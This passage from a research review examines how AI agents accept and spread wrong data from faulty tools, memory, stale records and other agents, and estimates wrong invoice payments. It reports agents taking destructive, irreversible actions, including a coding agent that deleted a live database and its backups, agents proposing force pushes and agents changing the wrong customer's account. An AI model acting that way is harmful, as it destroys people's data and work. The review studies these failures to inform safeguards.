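The researchers also examined the internal activity of three models after the code executor returned a number. A simple classifier could use this activity to identify almost perfectly which of the numbers a model accepted were wrong. This doesn't prove that the models recognized the errors, since altered numbers may also differ from correct ones in superficial ways, such as how many digits they have.

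They then tried activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it works. With a mild adjustment, Qwen3-30B adopted wrong results 45% of the time instead of 58%, and its share of right answers rose from 23% to 29%. Its accuracy did not fall when the executor was correct. An adjustment four times as strong cut that accuracy from 100% to 10%. In the other two models, steering reduced adoption somewhat but improved accuracy little or not at all.

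### Other tests with faulty tools

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would do better without a tool, which a high adoption rate doesn't show. They ran the same agent with correct evidence, misleading evidence or none. One test used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct one. The model Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct evidence, 22.3 with none and 4.7 when the misleading evidence was unrelated passages. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same conditions. In a small calculator test, 83% of answers were right when the calculator worked, 52% without its results and 14% when its results were wrong.

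An agent can score low because it believes something false or because it never finds anything useful, so these low scores don't measure how often agents accepted wrong data. With unrelated passages, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it probably often kept searching until it ran out. Running out of steps is less dangerous than using a wrong value, because an agent that never reaches an answer doesn't make a payment.

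The damage depended heavily on whether the bad evidence persisted. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its score with correct evidence throughout. A brief tool fault may therefore do little harm if the agent keeps searching, but an error in the source is more like persistent bad evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also found that simple repairs helped only a little. Warning agents that their tools might be unreliable raised scores by 1.4 to 5.7 points. Running each search twice and discarding results that didn't match helped Qwen2.5-7B slightly but made Llama 3.1 8B worse, because rejecting bad evidence helps only if the agent can answer without it. This check also wouldn't catch an error in the source, since both searches would return it. All of these models are from 2024, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

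*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with faulty tools and with difficult users, such as people who contradicted themselves. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8%. Faulty tools did more harm than difficult users. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 81% to 61% with faulty tools and to 72% with difficult users. Everyday faults would probably do less harm, because the researchers designed these faults to reduce a reference model's performance as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable.

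Tools that failed outright lowered scores the most in that study. In *AgentCheck*, all five agents instead did worst on data that was stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty, which arrives with no error message. The two results are compatible because an agent often can't finish a task without a working tool, but can easily recognize that the tool has failed. When asked for India's current population, three of the five *AgentCheck* agents gave a figure from the 2011 census, even though the data included the year. The other two read the year and found the latest figure.

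The evidence on whether extended reasoning helps is mixed. Wang and colleagues concluded that reasoning ability and robustness aren't closely related, and reported that reasoning models often build elaborate justifications for faulty data. Yang and colleagues found that two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible errors from every tool when they used extended reasoning. With the search tool, the larger model's adoption rate fell from 75.7% to 57.7%.

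The scores in *AgentNoiseBench* also favor reasoning more than the paper's conclusion suggests. Wang and colleagues ran eight models on the customer-service tasks with and without extended reasoning. Six of them lost a smaller share of their success rate to faulty tools when they used reasoning. Reasoning probably helps somewhat, but agents that use it still accept many wrong values.

Agents also tend to continue after their own mistakes. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), Xiong, Wang and colleagues found that older models often trusted the response to a tool call after entering a wrong value in it, and that larger models did little better.

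### Errors in the table itself

The experiments above altered what a tool returned. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the errors in the dataset itself. They wrote 53 questions about real data, such as the average taxi fare per mile, and altered up to 10% of the rows. Agents could run code and were told to watch for all five types of error the researchers introduced. The table shows how often three models gave exactly the right answer.

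| Condition of the table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Implausibly extreme values | 83.3% | 64.6% | 60.4% |
| Inconsistent formats | 79.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Invalid values, such as -1 for a fare | 54.7% | 54.7% | 41.5% |
| Missing values | 50.9% | 73.6% | 37.7% |
| Contradictions between cells | 41.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |

The last row is the most relevant to mistyped invoices. An invoice record that lists ten items at $148 each and an amount due of $14,800 contradicts itself. All three models got most questions of this kind wrong, although their instructions had warned them about contradictions. The scores don't show whether a model missed the error or noticed it and made the wrong correction.

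Writing code let agents apply routine fixes, such as dropping every row with a blank cell, without understanding what was wrong. With code, o4-mini was right 67.6% of the time when the correct fix was to drop rows, but only 44.8% of the time when it had to work out or replace a value using other cells. An agent that pays invoices needs to be able to correct the value rather than drop the row, because the supplier still expects payment.

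These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. But the test was easier than real work in one respect. Gu and colleagues needed each question to have a single correct answer, so they used only errors that an agent could find and fix from the table. If an invoice file lists only the amount due, with no quantity or price, an agent can't detect a plausible typing error from the row alone.

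There is little newer evidence on source errors. *DataTrace* (2026) tested whether agents could trace a database problem to its origin, and three existing agent programs failed to trace faults to the source data. Those with access to an incident tracker didn't consult it, even when it contained a user's report of the problem. All three ran on GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, so this is weak evidence about the best current agents.

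GPT-5 did better in *DataTrace* when an error message revealed the answer, for example by naming a renamed column. In another case, it identified the right type of fault but placed it in the wrong table.

### Whether agents are right to trust their tools

Trusting a tool is usually the right choice. People give agents tools because a model's memory is incomplete and out of date, and an agent that doubted every result would be slow and often wrong. In Yang and colleagues' tests of instructions, the six models answered about 53% of the search questions correctly on their own and 94% with correct search results. At those rates, an agent that believed every result, and answered wrongly whenever a result was wrong, would still do better with search than without it unless more than about 44% of results were wrong.

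For arithmetic, the same six models were right about 86% of the time alone and almost always with a working code executor. So agents would do better without the executor only if it were wrong more than about 14% of the time. Spreadsheet cell error rates of a few percent are well below both limits.

The override rate partly addresses this defense because it excludes questions that a model couldn't answer alone, where it had little choice but to trust the tool. On the remaining questions, the model could produce the right answer by itself but often abandoned it when the tool returned wrong data.

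The answer is only partial because a model can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right about half the time, deferring to search results is reasonable, even on questions it would have answered correctly. This is especially true of facts that change, such as who holds an office. The override rate counts the cases where deferring did harm, but not the many where a correct search result would have replaced a wrong memory.

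Some of the behavior is still hard to defend. For facts that never change, the override rate in search was 53.9%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading altered search results. The GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the calculations on their own, but gave up 49% to 60% of those right answers when the executor returned a different result. Agents also adopted 12.6% of the answers taken from unrelated questions, such as "11" for a chancellor's name, which no sensible degree of trust in the tool would justify. Even when it is reasonable to use the tool's value, an agent that has noticed a conflict can still mention it.

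The override rate is of little use for private records. A model can't know from its training what a company owes a particular supplier, so it has no correct answer to give up. General knowledge also couldn't have helped the agents that changed the wrong account and leaked the other customer's data in the retail test by Zhao and colleagues.

Agents probably adopt wrong values more often when the data is private. In Yang and colleagues' sub-agent test, agents adopted 24.0% of false claims about well-known papers published before the models' training data ended and 55.4% of those about papers published later.

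In the researchers' test that came closest to using private data, agents answered multiple-choice questions about long documents they could consult only through a sub-agent's report. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report, agents chose the matching wrong answer 94.7% of the time. The override rate was 91.9%, but it means little here because the models got only 40% of the questions right without the report, and with four choices per question, some of those answers must have been lucky guesses.

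An agent in that position has no reason to doubt a plausible value, so accepting it isn't a failure of reasoning.

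## How wrong data spreads through later steps, stored records and other agents

An agent that accepts a wrong value may use it again in later steps of the same task. If the agent saves the value to a database or to its memory (notes that its software stores after one task and supplies in later ones), other tasks can use it too. The agent may also send the value to another agent in a message. An error cascade is a chain in which one wrong value causes further wrong values or actions.

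Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers inject errors. These studies show how far an error spreads, but not how often errors arise. Fewer studies track errors that arise naturally.

### Later steps in the same task

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, had seven models do the same simulated calendar, weather and medical tasks twice. In the second run, Gurram's software changed one detail of the agent's first tool call before the tool received it. For example, a request for the weather in London became one for Manchester, so the tool returned accurate data about the wrong city.

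This injected error raised the share of tasks that ended wrongly from 52.4% to 74.5%. The share rose more, from 26.3% to 71.0%, in the 376 pairs of runs where none of the agent's calls returned an error message. In those pairs, 186 of the 277 tasks that agents had completed correctly in the first run went wrong in the second. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong city and repeat the call.

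The error rates are high even without the injected error, partly because Gurram's software didn't tell the models which details each tool needed. The models are also old. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, made no tool call in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so it rarely read the wrong data and failed about 95% of the tasks with or without the injected error. A score that barely changes is therefore not enough to show that an agent resists wrong data.

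*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined where in a single tool call an agent first goes wrong. Seven models succeeded 97.9% of the time under normal conditions, but only 45.5% when the researchers altered what the tool returned. Some altered returns had lost so much information that a person couldn't recover the answer either. The visible mistake came from an earlier one in the same call in only 0.3% of the failures, so agents nearly always went wrong while reading the altered return. Each test ended after one call, so the results don't show how often a wrong return affects later calls.

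Natural errors also build up over a task. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compared small models' performance with what they achieved when the history contained no mistakes. It reports that by the sixth step of a chain, a model's own earlier mistakes had reduced its performance by roughly 70% from that baseline. Such figures depend on the scoring. If an agent gets a wrong value at step two and uses it correctly at step three, a benchmark that compares every step with a reference answer marks both steps wrong, so it can't distinguish an error carried forward from a new one.

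*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) traces a naturally occurring mistake through one task, in which an agent running Qwen3.7-Max compared two weather forecasting systems. After an error message, the agent fixed one half of a formula but left the other half dividing by the number of latitudes in the data (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240). This would make its reported forecast errors about 41% too large. Both systems' figures were too large by the same proportion, so the comparison between them still looked right, and the agent missed the mistake when it reviewed its own work.

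A single error can cause several wrong actions when the later steps change records or send messages. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave agents tasks such as finding a customer's account, adding a note to it, changing its renewal date and emailing its owner. They deliberately added a message identifying the wrong account or other record to the history. Across 1,280 runs with eight models, the agents took 907 actions on wrong records. An agent that looks up the owner of the wrong account also emails the wrong person, and the lookup gives no sign of a problem.

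When agents had to trust the history and keep the first record they had chosen, which is an intuitive way to stop them from switching accounts partway through, wrong actions rose sharply to 2,746. When a second, cheaper model checked the choice against the original instruction, wrong actions fell to 189, but the agents asked many more unnecessary questions.

Keeping the first record helps when it is right. In Babu and Indukuri's tests with no injected error, agents that had started with the right record later switched to a wrong one in 18% of tasks. These tasks contained many similarly named records, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

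Later steps can also expose an error, but *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may return the contradicting data in time, too late or not at all. An agent about to pay $14,800 might first look up the purchase order and find the correct amount, $1,480. It might instead find the correct amount on a supplier's statement after paying, or never see another record of it. Two tests with the same injected error can therefore give agents very different chances to recover.

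### Why a write is different

Suppose an invoice file correctly lists $1,480, but a faulty tool returns $14,800. If the agent only reports the wrong amount in a chat, staff can discard the answer, and the next agent to open the file will probably find $1,480.

If the agent instead "corrects" the file to $14,800, it overwrites the right amount, and the payment agent, the monthly report and the budget forecast will all use the wrong one. Before the write, rereading the file would have fixed the corrupted return. The write turns it into a source error for every later reader, and deleting the first agent's conversation doesn't restore the right amount.

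An agent's memory can also spread wrong data. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that a summary written months earlier can override fresh evidence because the search software ranks it higher. They reviewed 435 works and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving such records than on controlling or correcting them.

### Which stored records change an action

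*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a stored record decision-critical if changing or removing it, while everything else stays the same, changes the action the agent proposes. In the invoice example, someone could replace the supplier's stored bank account number and ask the agent to plan the payment again. The account number is decision-critical if the payment's destination changes. Changing the supplier's phone number would probably not affect the payment.

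Removing a record to see whether the agent's plan changes can show whether the record affects the decision, but not whether it is correct. Removing a correct account number can change the plan too, so a separate check has to establish whether the record is right. Models can also propose different actions from identical inputs, so a single changed plan may be due to chance. And if two records contain the same wrong number, removing one may change nothing, because the agent can still use the other.

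Peng and colleagues measured how wrong records affected an agent's work on 150 coding tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the main model. For each task, they changed or removed one record and kept the other records, the instructions and the files the same. In one example, the agent had a stored record that a shared branch of a project's code was unprotected, although the project's rules now protected it. The agent proposed a force push, which can overwrite other people's work on that branch.

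| Condition of the record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the wrong record prevented most unsafe actions but few failures, because the agent needed the information. When the StateWise system checked and repaired the record before the agent acted, 93.3% of outcomes were correct and safe.

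A wrong record can keep causing failures until someone corrects it. The researchers also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and files between tasks but keeping the memory. Agents completed 91.7% of the last three tasks correctly and safely with a correct record, but only 1.0% with a wrong one. Adding a system that intervenes in risky actions raised the wrong-record rate to only 2.1%, because it left the record uncorrected.

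Researchers injected all of these errors. Peng and colleagues looked for natural ones in 100 real coding sessions. A model picked out 60 possible cases in which an agent's use of outdated information led to a failure, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. Of these, 40 remained after a check of the cited passages and their order. This is good evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but not a reliable estimate of how often.

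### Records that go out of date

A record can become wrong without anyone changing it. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulated a company whose employees, software licenses, prices and contracts changed from day to day. One model answered 180 questions about the company from stored copies of its data. An answer counted as a freshness error if it had been right when the copy was last updated but was wrong when the question was asked. The researchers didn't falsify any values, so these errors came only from the simulated changes.

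When the copies had gone 28 days without an update, the agent made 45 freshness errors, compared with four when they were updated on a schedule. After one day, it made the same seven errors with or without scheduled updates.

Age alone was a poor guide to which records were wrong. The copies of the contract terms were 29 days old because they were scheduled for an update only every 30 days, but they caused no errors in the 28-day test because contracts rarely changed. Prices changed more often, and their copies caused all four remaining errors despite weekly updates. The risk depends on both how long a copy goes without an update and how often the original changes. An old list of suppliers' bank accounts can be mostly right, because an account may stay the same for years, but one missed change can send a whole payment to the wrong account.

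Memory systems can also return old values after receiving new ones. In a test in *MoM* (2026), the memory product Mem0 gave outdated answers to 44% of the questions scored for this problem when the history was short and to 59% when it was longest.

An agent may also find a plan but not its cancellation. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) found that the memory systems it tested omitted or misstated which records had expired or been replaced or withdrawn. It also scored how well models could tell whether a memory contained a record they shouldn't use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.73 when given an accurate summary of the records' status, but 0.60 when given the information that one of the memory systems had recorded.

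A conclusion can stop being true even when the records it is based on are all accurate. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes this problem. It could arise if an agent saves the note "approved supplier" and the company later changes its approval rules. The note still records the old decision accurately, but the supplier may no longer qualify.

### Conclusions stored without their sources

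To save space, memory systems often keep a conclusion and discard the evidence behind it. An agent that has only the note "we owe this supplier $14,800" can't recalculate the amount when someone questions it.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a Llama model could correct a stored conclusion. With the source restored, the model corrected nearly all of the arithmetic problems and 76% to 82% of the logic problems. It did about as well when the user said only that something was wrong as when they pointed to the error. Without the source, its success rate stayed at the lowest level whichever correction it received. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that, in all five models tested, one wrong conclusion in memory led to confident wrong results through the rest of a chain of steps.

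Developers can accidentally lose the record of where stored information came from or how much evidence supports it. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a product that merged similar lessons from earlier tasks. An early version silently dropped the number of cases supporting each lesson. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that loss of sources was the clearest systematic failure in the memory systems it tested. Storage is only part of the problem, because even a model with the complete history scored only 66.1% on questions about where information came from.

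When memories are stored without their sources, it is also hard to tell whether two matching memories are independent or copies of the same mistake. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) therefore doesn't count earlier memories as independent evidence when checking a claim from the same history.

New evidence may correct only part of a memory. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly recorded that it was in a bathroom and that an empty pot contained an unknown substance. The agent's observations contradicted both claims, but an update corrected only the location, which later became wrong again.

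*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined natural memory errors in tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. An AI judge attributed 52% of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item itself was wrong in 20% of the failures. In the others, the agent mostly misused a valid item or applied it where it didn't belong. These percentages cover only selected failures, so they don't show how often memory does harm overall.

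### From one agent to another

When agents divide up a task, one agent's output becomes another's input. How far an error spreads depends partly on how the agents are connected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 29,000 runs in which researchers injected faults into messages between agents. Groups with a flat structure completed 53% of tasks, compared with about 3% for groups arranged in a sequence or a hierarchy. In the flat groups, the right evidence could still reach an agent by another path.

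More connections can also help an error spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition for an error to spread in its early stages:

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the rate at which agents adopt an error from the agents that message them, and δ is the rate at which agents with the error correct it. ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. If every agent receives messages from three others, ρ(A) is 3.

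Each round multiplies the number of agents with the error by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A). With three connections per agent (ρ(A) = 3), an adoption rate (β) of 20% and a correction rate (δ) of 50%, the number grows by about 10% per round. If the correction rate rises to 70%, the number shrinks by about 10% per round. The formula works only while few agents have the error, because growth slows as the error reaches the rest of the group.

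A coordinator that catches agents' errors can also make a wrong result less likely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models a task split among several agents, in which any uncaught error makes the result wrong. If four agents each have a 5% chance of making an error, the chance of a wrong result is about 19%. If a coordinator catches 60% of the errors, that chance falls to about 8%.

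The same paper quotes measured "error-amplification factors" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a coordinator. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two such factors. One compares a group's error rate with a single agent's, and the other estimates the extra work caused by poor coordination. A group could have 17.2 times a single agent's error rate only if the single agent failed less than 6% of the time, so the quoted figure shouldn't be taken to mean 17 times as many wrong results.

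Groups of agents are much better at containing an error that only one of them has seen than one they have all seen. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including voting, debate and a hierarchy, on questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. A factual error injected into a single agent's input reduced accuracy by an average of about 2 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. An error in the input that the agents shared reduced it by 16 to 27 points.

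The effect of the shared error also depended on how the agents were arranged. One model's accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in a mesh, where agents are densely connected, but only from 34% to 28% in an arrangement with rounds of feedback.

An error in the invoice file is like the shared error in this experiment. If three agents read the same wrong cell and vote on the payment, they may all approve $14,800. An agent that checks the purchase order has a reason to object.

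## Estimating how many wrong writes to expect

A wrong record leads to a wrong write only if the agent uses the wrong value and no check stops it. For a batch of writes, the expected number of wrong ones is

W = N × p × a × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of writes, p is the chance that the input to a write is wrong, a is the chance that the agent adopts a wrong input, and d is the chance that a check catches the error before the write takes effect.

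In the invoice example, N is 10,000. Suppose 1% of the amounts are wrong, the agent adopts 68% of the wrong amounts, and a reviewer catches 56% of those. The file then contains 100 wrong amounts, the agent tries to pay 68 of them, and about 30 wrong payments go through.

These rates come from different settings. The 1% is close to the share of wrong formulas that auditors found in business spreadsheets. The 68% is an average for false web search results in experiments by Yang and colleagues, and the 56% comes from students who inspected small income statements. Nobody has measured all three on the same records, so the result illustrates how the rates combine and isn't a forecast for any company.

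### Why 30 may be too low

An adoption rate of 68% is probably too low for supplier invoices, because a model has no knowledge of its own about what a company owes. Zhao and colleagues prove a related result about customer records. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether one or two records match a request, the agent acts equally often in both cases, at least until it asks someone. A general instruction to be careful changes both rates equally.

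Likewise, if nothing the agent can read distinguishes a wrong amount from a right one, an agent that pays 99% of the right amounts will also pay 99% of the wrong ones. With full adoption, the estimate rises from 30 wrong payments to 44, or to 100 if nobody reviews the payments.

Multiplying averages can also give too low an estimate when the same errors tend to fool both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose half of the 100 wrong amounts are obvious and half are plausible. The agent adopts 45% of the obvious ones and 91% of the plausible ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones the agent adopts and 32% of the plausible ones. The averages are still 68% and 56%, but about 35 wrong payments go through, not the 30 that multiplying the averages predicts.

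The formula also leaves out mistakes that an agent makes with correct data, such as paying the same invoice twice.

### One wrong cell behind every payment

If errors in the 10,000 amounts are independent, the number of wrong payments will usually be between about 19 and 41. But if every amount depends on one shared cell, such as a tax rate, either all the amounts are wrong or none are, as with a copied formula. Suppose the cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the agent and the reviewer treat all the payments alike. Then there is a 0.3% chance of 10,000 wrong payments and a 99.7% chance of none, which still averages 30.

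Checking a few payments is much more likely to catch a shared error than scattered ones. If a reviewer compares 20 random payments with the suppliers' invoices, the sample has only an 18% chance of including any of 100 scattered errors. But if the tax rate is wrong, all 20 payments will differ from the invoices.

An outdated instruction can have the same effect as a shared cell. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent processes a $45,000 invoice using a written procedure with a standard process for invoices under $50,000. The company now requires its procurement department to review anything over $25,000, but nobody has updated the procedure. The supplier's record has a field showing that a review is required, but the procedure doesn't include a step to check it, so the agent ignores it. Every invoice between $25,000 and $50,000 could skip the review for the same reason.

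### Size of loss and time to discovery

The number of wrong payments is a poor measure of their cost. A company that overpays 30 invoices of $1,480 each by 3% loses $1,332, but it loses $399,600 if it adds a zero to each payment.

The errors that Powell and colleagues found in 25 business spreadsheets varied even more, from less than $10,000 to more than $110 million. When errors vary this much, their average depends mostly on the largest one, so a company can't learn much about its expected loss from a few past errors.

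The loss also depends on whether someone can undo the write. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a February 2026 incident at DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data. A coding agent ran a command to delete systems, relying on an out-of-date file that listed them. The command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. DataTalks.Club got the data back a day later only because Amazon's cloud support had another copy.

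In their own trials with small models, Kaya and colleagues found that permanent data loss on the same kinds of tasks varied widely between database programs. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected data in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table. The MySQL figure may be too high because the researchers had cleared a log that can help restore data.

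The count also depends on how long an error goes undiscovered. If a supplier's old account number stays in the file for six monthly payment runs, one wrong cell causes six wrong payments. An estimate for repeated writes therefore has to include every run until someone discovers the error.

The faster an agent works, the more wrong writes it can make before someone notices the mistake. Suppose a wrong tax rate affects all 10,000 invoices and a supplier complains after three days. A clerk who pays 200 invoices a day will have made 600 wrong payments by then, while an agent may have made all 10,000 on the first day.

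There is little evidence on how long agents' errors last. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that, in benchmark runs, misread information led to a visible failure after a median of 8.5 steps, compared with five for invented facts. Only ten cases involved misread information, and steps in a benchmark don't show how many days an error would last in a company.

### Error rates in business records

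The 1% in the estimate comes from formulas, but staff typed many of the invoice amounts. The best measurements of typed data come from clinical research, where staff often compare a database with the original documents. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combined results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. The table applies its average error rates to the 10,000 invoices. The last two columns assume that a reviewer catches 56% of the errors.

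| How the data was entered | Fields with errors | Wrong amounts | Wrong payments, 68% adoption | Wrong payments, full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people typed it and a third settled differences | 0.14% | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| One person typed it | 0.29% | 29 | 9 | 13 |
| Software scanned a form | 0.74% | 74 | 22 | 33 |
| Staff found it in medical records and copied it | 6.57% | 657 | 197 | 289 |

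For a clerk, retyping an invoice total is similar to single entry, while finding an agreed price in a contract and a series of emails is more like extracting data from a medical record. So an error rate of 1% is probably too high for simple typing and too low for values that someone has to find and interpret.

Individual databases varied widely around the averages, from 2 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields. Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The review standard can have an even larger effect. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write medical notes, the share of notes flagged for errors rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard changed.

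Typed errors also cluster, as spreadsheet errors do. At one of four sites described in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa*, 1.54% of values were wrong before correction. Only 44% of participants had any wrong values, and they averaged 35 each. If the errors had been spread at random, nearly every participant would have had at least one.

Error rates are much higher for whole records than for single fields, because one wrong field is enough to make a record count as wrong. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Seizing Opportunity in Data Quality* describes a study in which 75 executives each reviewed their department's last 100 records. On average, 47% of the records had at least one critical error. Each record covered 10 to 15 important fields, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 3% of companies have data that passes quality standards tests*, so 100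 records contained 1,000 to 1,500 fields. If each of the 47 flawed records had one wrong field, about 3% to 5% of the fields were wrong. The true rate could be higher, since some records may have had several errors and the executives marked only obvious ones.

Stock records are less accurate still. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found that 65% of nearly 370,000 records at 37 stores of one retailer were wrong. These errors are more like stale data than mistyped invoices, because theft, spoilage and misplaced goods can change the stock without anyone updating the record.

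### Automatic reordering in shops

Stock records also provide the closest measured comparison to an agent acting on naturally wrong data. Many retailers use software that orders more of a product when its recorded stock runs low. If the record shows ten cartons of milk but the shelf is empty, the software orders nothing. It has no way to detect the error, so its adoption rate is effectively 100%.

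*Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing* (Rekik, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) studied 11 stores of a British grocer and again found errors in about 65% of records. The typical error was only three or four units. The stores counted stock every 91 to 244 days, so an error could last for months.

The researchers then had staff in one store count the stock and correct the records, and compared its sales with those of a similar store. Over the next two months, the count raised sales by about 11%. The whole gain came from products whose records had shown too much stock, which are the ones the software would have failed to reorder.

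This is good evidence that ordinary record errors can cause costly automatic decisions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only one store received the extra count. Before the count, a team tidied that store and returned misplaced goods to their shelves. Rekik and colleagues also measured sales, not the number of wrong orders.

### Whether the spreadsheet evidence applies to agents

The main reason to expect agents to do worse is that they can replace the person who would have noticed a problem. A clerk may remember that a supplier's bills are usually around $1,500 and question one for $14,800. The managers Caulkins and colleagues interviewed used similar knowledge to catch large spreadsheet errors.

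Some systems reduce human review on purpose. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice system in which AI models extract the data and software checks that the numbers agree, for example that the subtotal and tax add up to the total. When these checks pass, the system raises its confidence to near certainty, so people review fewer documents. They spend about 45 seconds on each flagged document, compared with 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. But a wrong bank account can pass these checks because it doesn't affect the arithmetic. If no person reviews that invoice, the 56% detection rate doesn't apply.

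On the other hand, agents and the software around them can check every record cheaply. A person who spends 45 seconds on each invoice would need 125 hours to review 10,000 of them. In *Schemas That Hold* (2026), AI models propose how to load scientific tables into a database, ordinary code checks the proposals, and people approve the result. The system matched 45.1 million values with the database and caught all nine errors the researchers had planted, for less than $0.50 per dataset. Matching values shows that the data arrived intact, but the source itself could still be wrong.

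Faster bookkeeping could also expose errors sooner, because accountants usually compare the books with bank statements when they close them. Murray (2025) reports on a study by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie, which found that accountants using generative AI closed their clients' monthly books 7.5 days faster. In that study, however, accountants remained in charge of the work.

Cheap checks can find only errors that leave a trace. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated reviews of applications for SNAP, the US program that helps poor households buy food. Reviews cost about seven times as much when a statistical model alone chose which cases staff should check as when AI also flagged specific problems. The simulation assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a case file and none of the others, such as income from a job the applicant never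 mentioned.

Private records may be harder for AI to correct than tests on public data suggest. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to repair a table of films in which some cells gave a range of years instead of the right year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 91% of these cells when the films were real, but only 18% when the researchers replaced the names with invented ones and left the years unchanged. A company's small suppliers may be as unfamiliar to a model as the invented films.

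Models also changed values they should have kept. The researchers assigned different directors to well-known films and told the models to rely on the table. Commercial systems still changed up to 40% of those directors back to the real ones, depending on the model. An AI reviewer might similarly replace a correct but unusual invoice amount. People can make this kind of mistake too. Rekik and colleagues cite a 1960 study that attributed about 80% of stock discrepancies at a US government supply facility to the procedures for correcting discrepancies.

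Whether agents do better or worse than human reviewers therefore depends largely on how many errors contradict another record. Suppose automatic checks catch 90% of those errors and none of the rest. They will catch more errors than a person with a 56% detection rate only if more than about 62% of all errors contradict another record. If half do, 55 of the 100 wrong amounts will get through, compared with 44 under human review. Using both would probably be better than using either alone, but it would give up some of the savings that make agents attractive.

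### How to test the estimate

No published study appears to have counted how often naturally occurring errors in business records lead AI agents to make wrong writes. In the retail test by Zhao and colleagues, agents changed the wrong accounts, but the researchers had added the confusing customer. The DataTalks.Club incident began with naturally stale data, but a single case can't show how often such errors cause harm.

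Two benchmarks that use real company data come close to the missing study. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* describes AccountingBench, which tests whether models can close a real business's books using a year of its data. It measures bookkeeping skill but doesn't track what happens to errors already in the records. *Finch* contains 384 office tasks based on 1,710 spreadsheets from Enron and other companies, and keeps the files as messy as they were. It could be used for the missing study if auditors first identified which cells are wrong.

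SNAP's quality control offers a model for that study. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors reread each file, interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find income that nobody reported. They record which part of the case was wrong and why. A payment counts as an error if it is off by more than a set amount ($56 in 2024). The official error rate adds overpayments to underpayments instead of letting them cancel out.

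A similar study of invoices could work as follows:

1. Before the agent runs, auditors draw a random sample of invoices and confirm the amounts and bank accounts with the suppliers. This measures how many inputs are wrong.
2. The agent processes the whole file with its usual tools and checks, but its payments go to a test copy of the payment system.
3. For each wrong input, the researchers record whether the agent read it, used it or questioned it, and which check stopped the payment, if any did.
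4. Clerks process the same invoices in their usual way, which shows whether the agent makes more wrong payments than the people it would replace.

The study would need a large sample. If 30 in 10,000 payments are wrong, a sample of 1,000 will contain about three. A count of three would fit a true rate from about 6 to 88 per 10,000. With 30 wrong payments in a sample of 10,000, the range narrows to about 20 to 43. The invoices should also come from many companies, because 10,000 rows from one company may all depend on the same formula.

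## Checks between the data and the write

A company can check for errors when data arrives, when an agent is about to rely on a fact, when the agent proposes a payment, and after the payment has gone out. Each check compares the data with something different, so each misses different errors.

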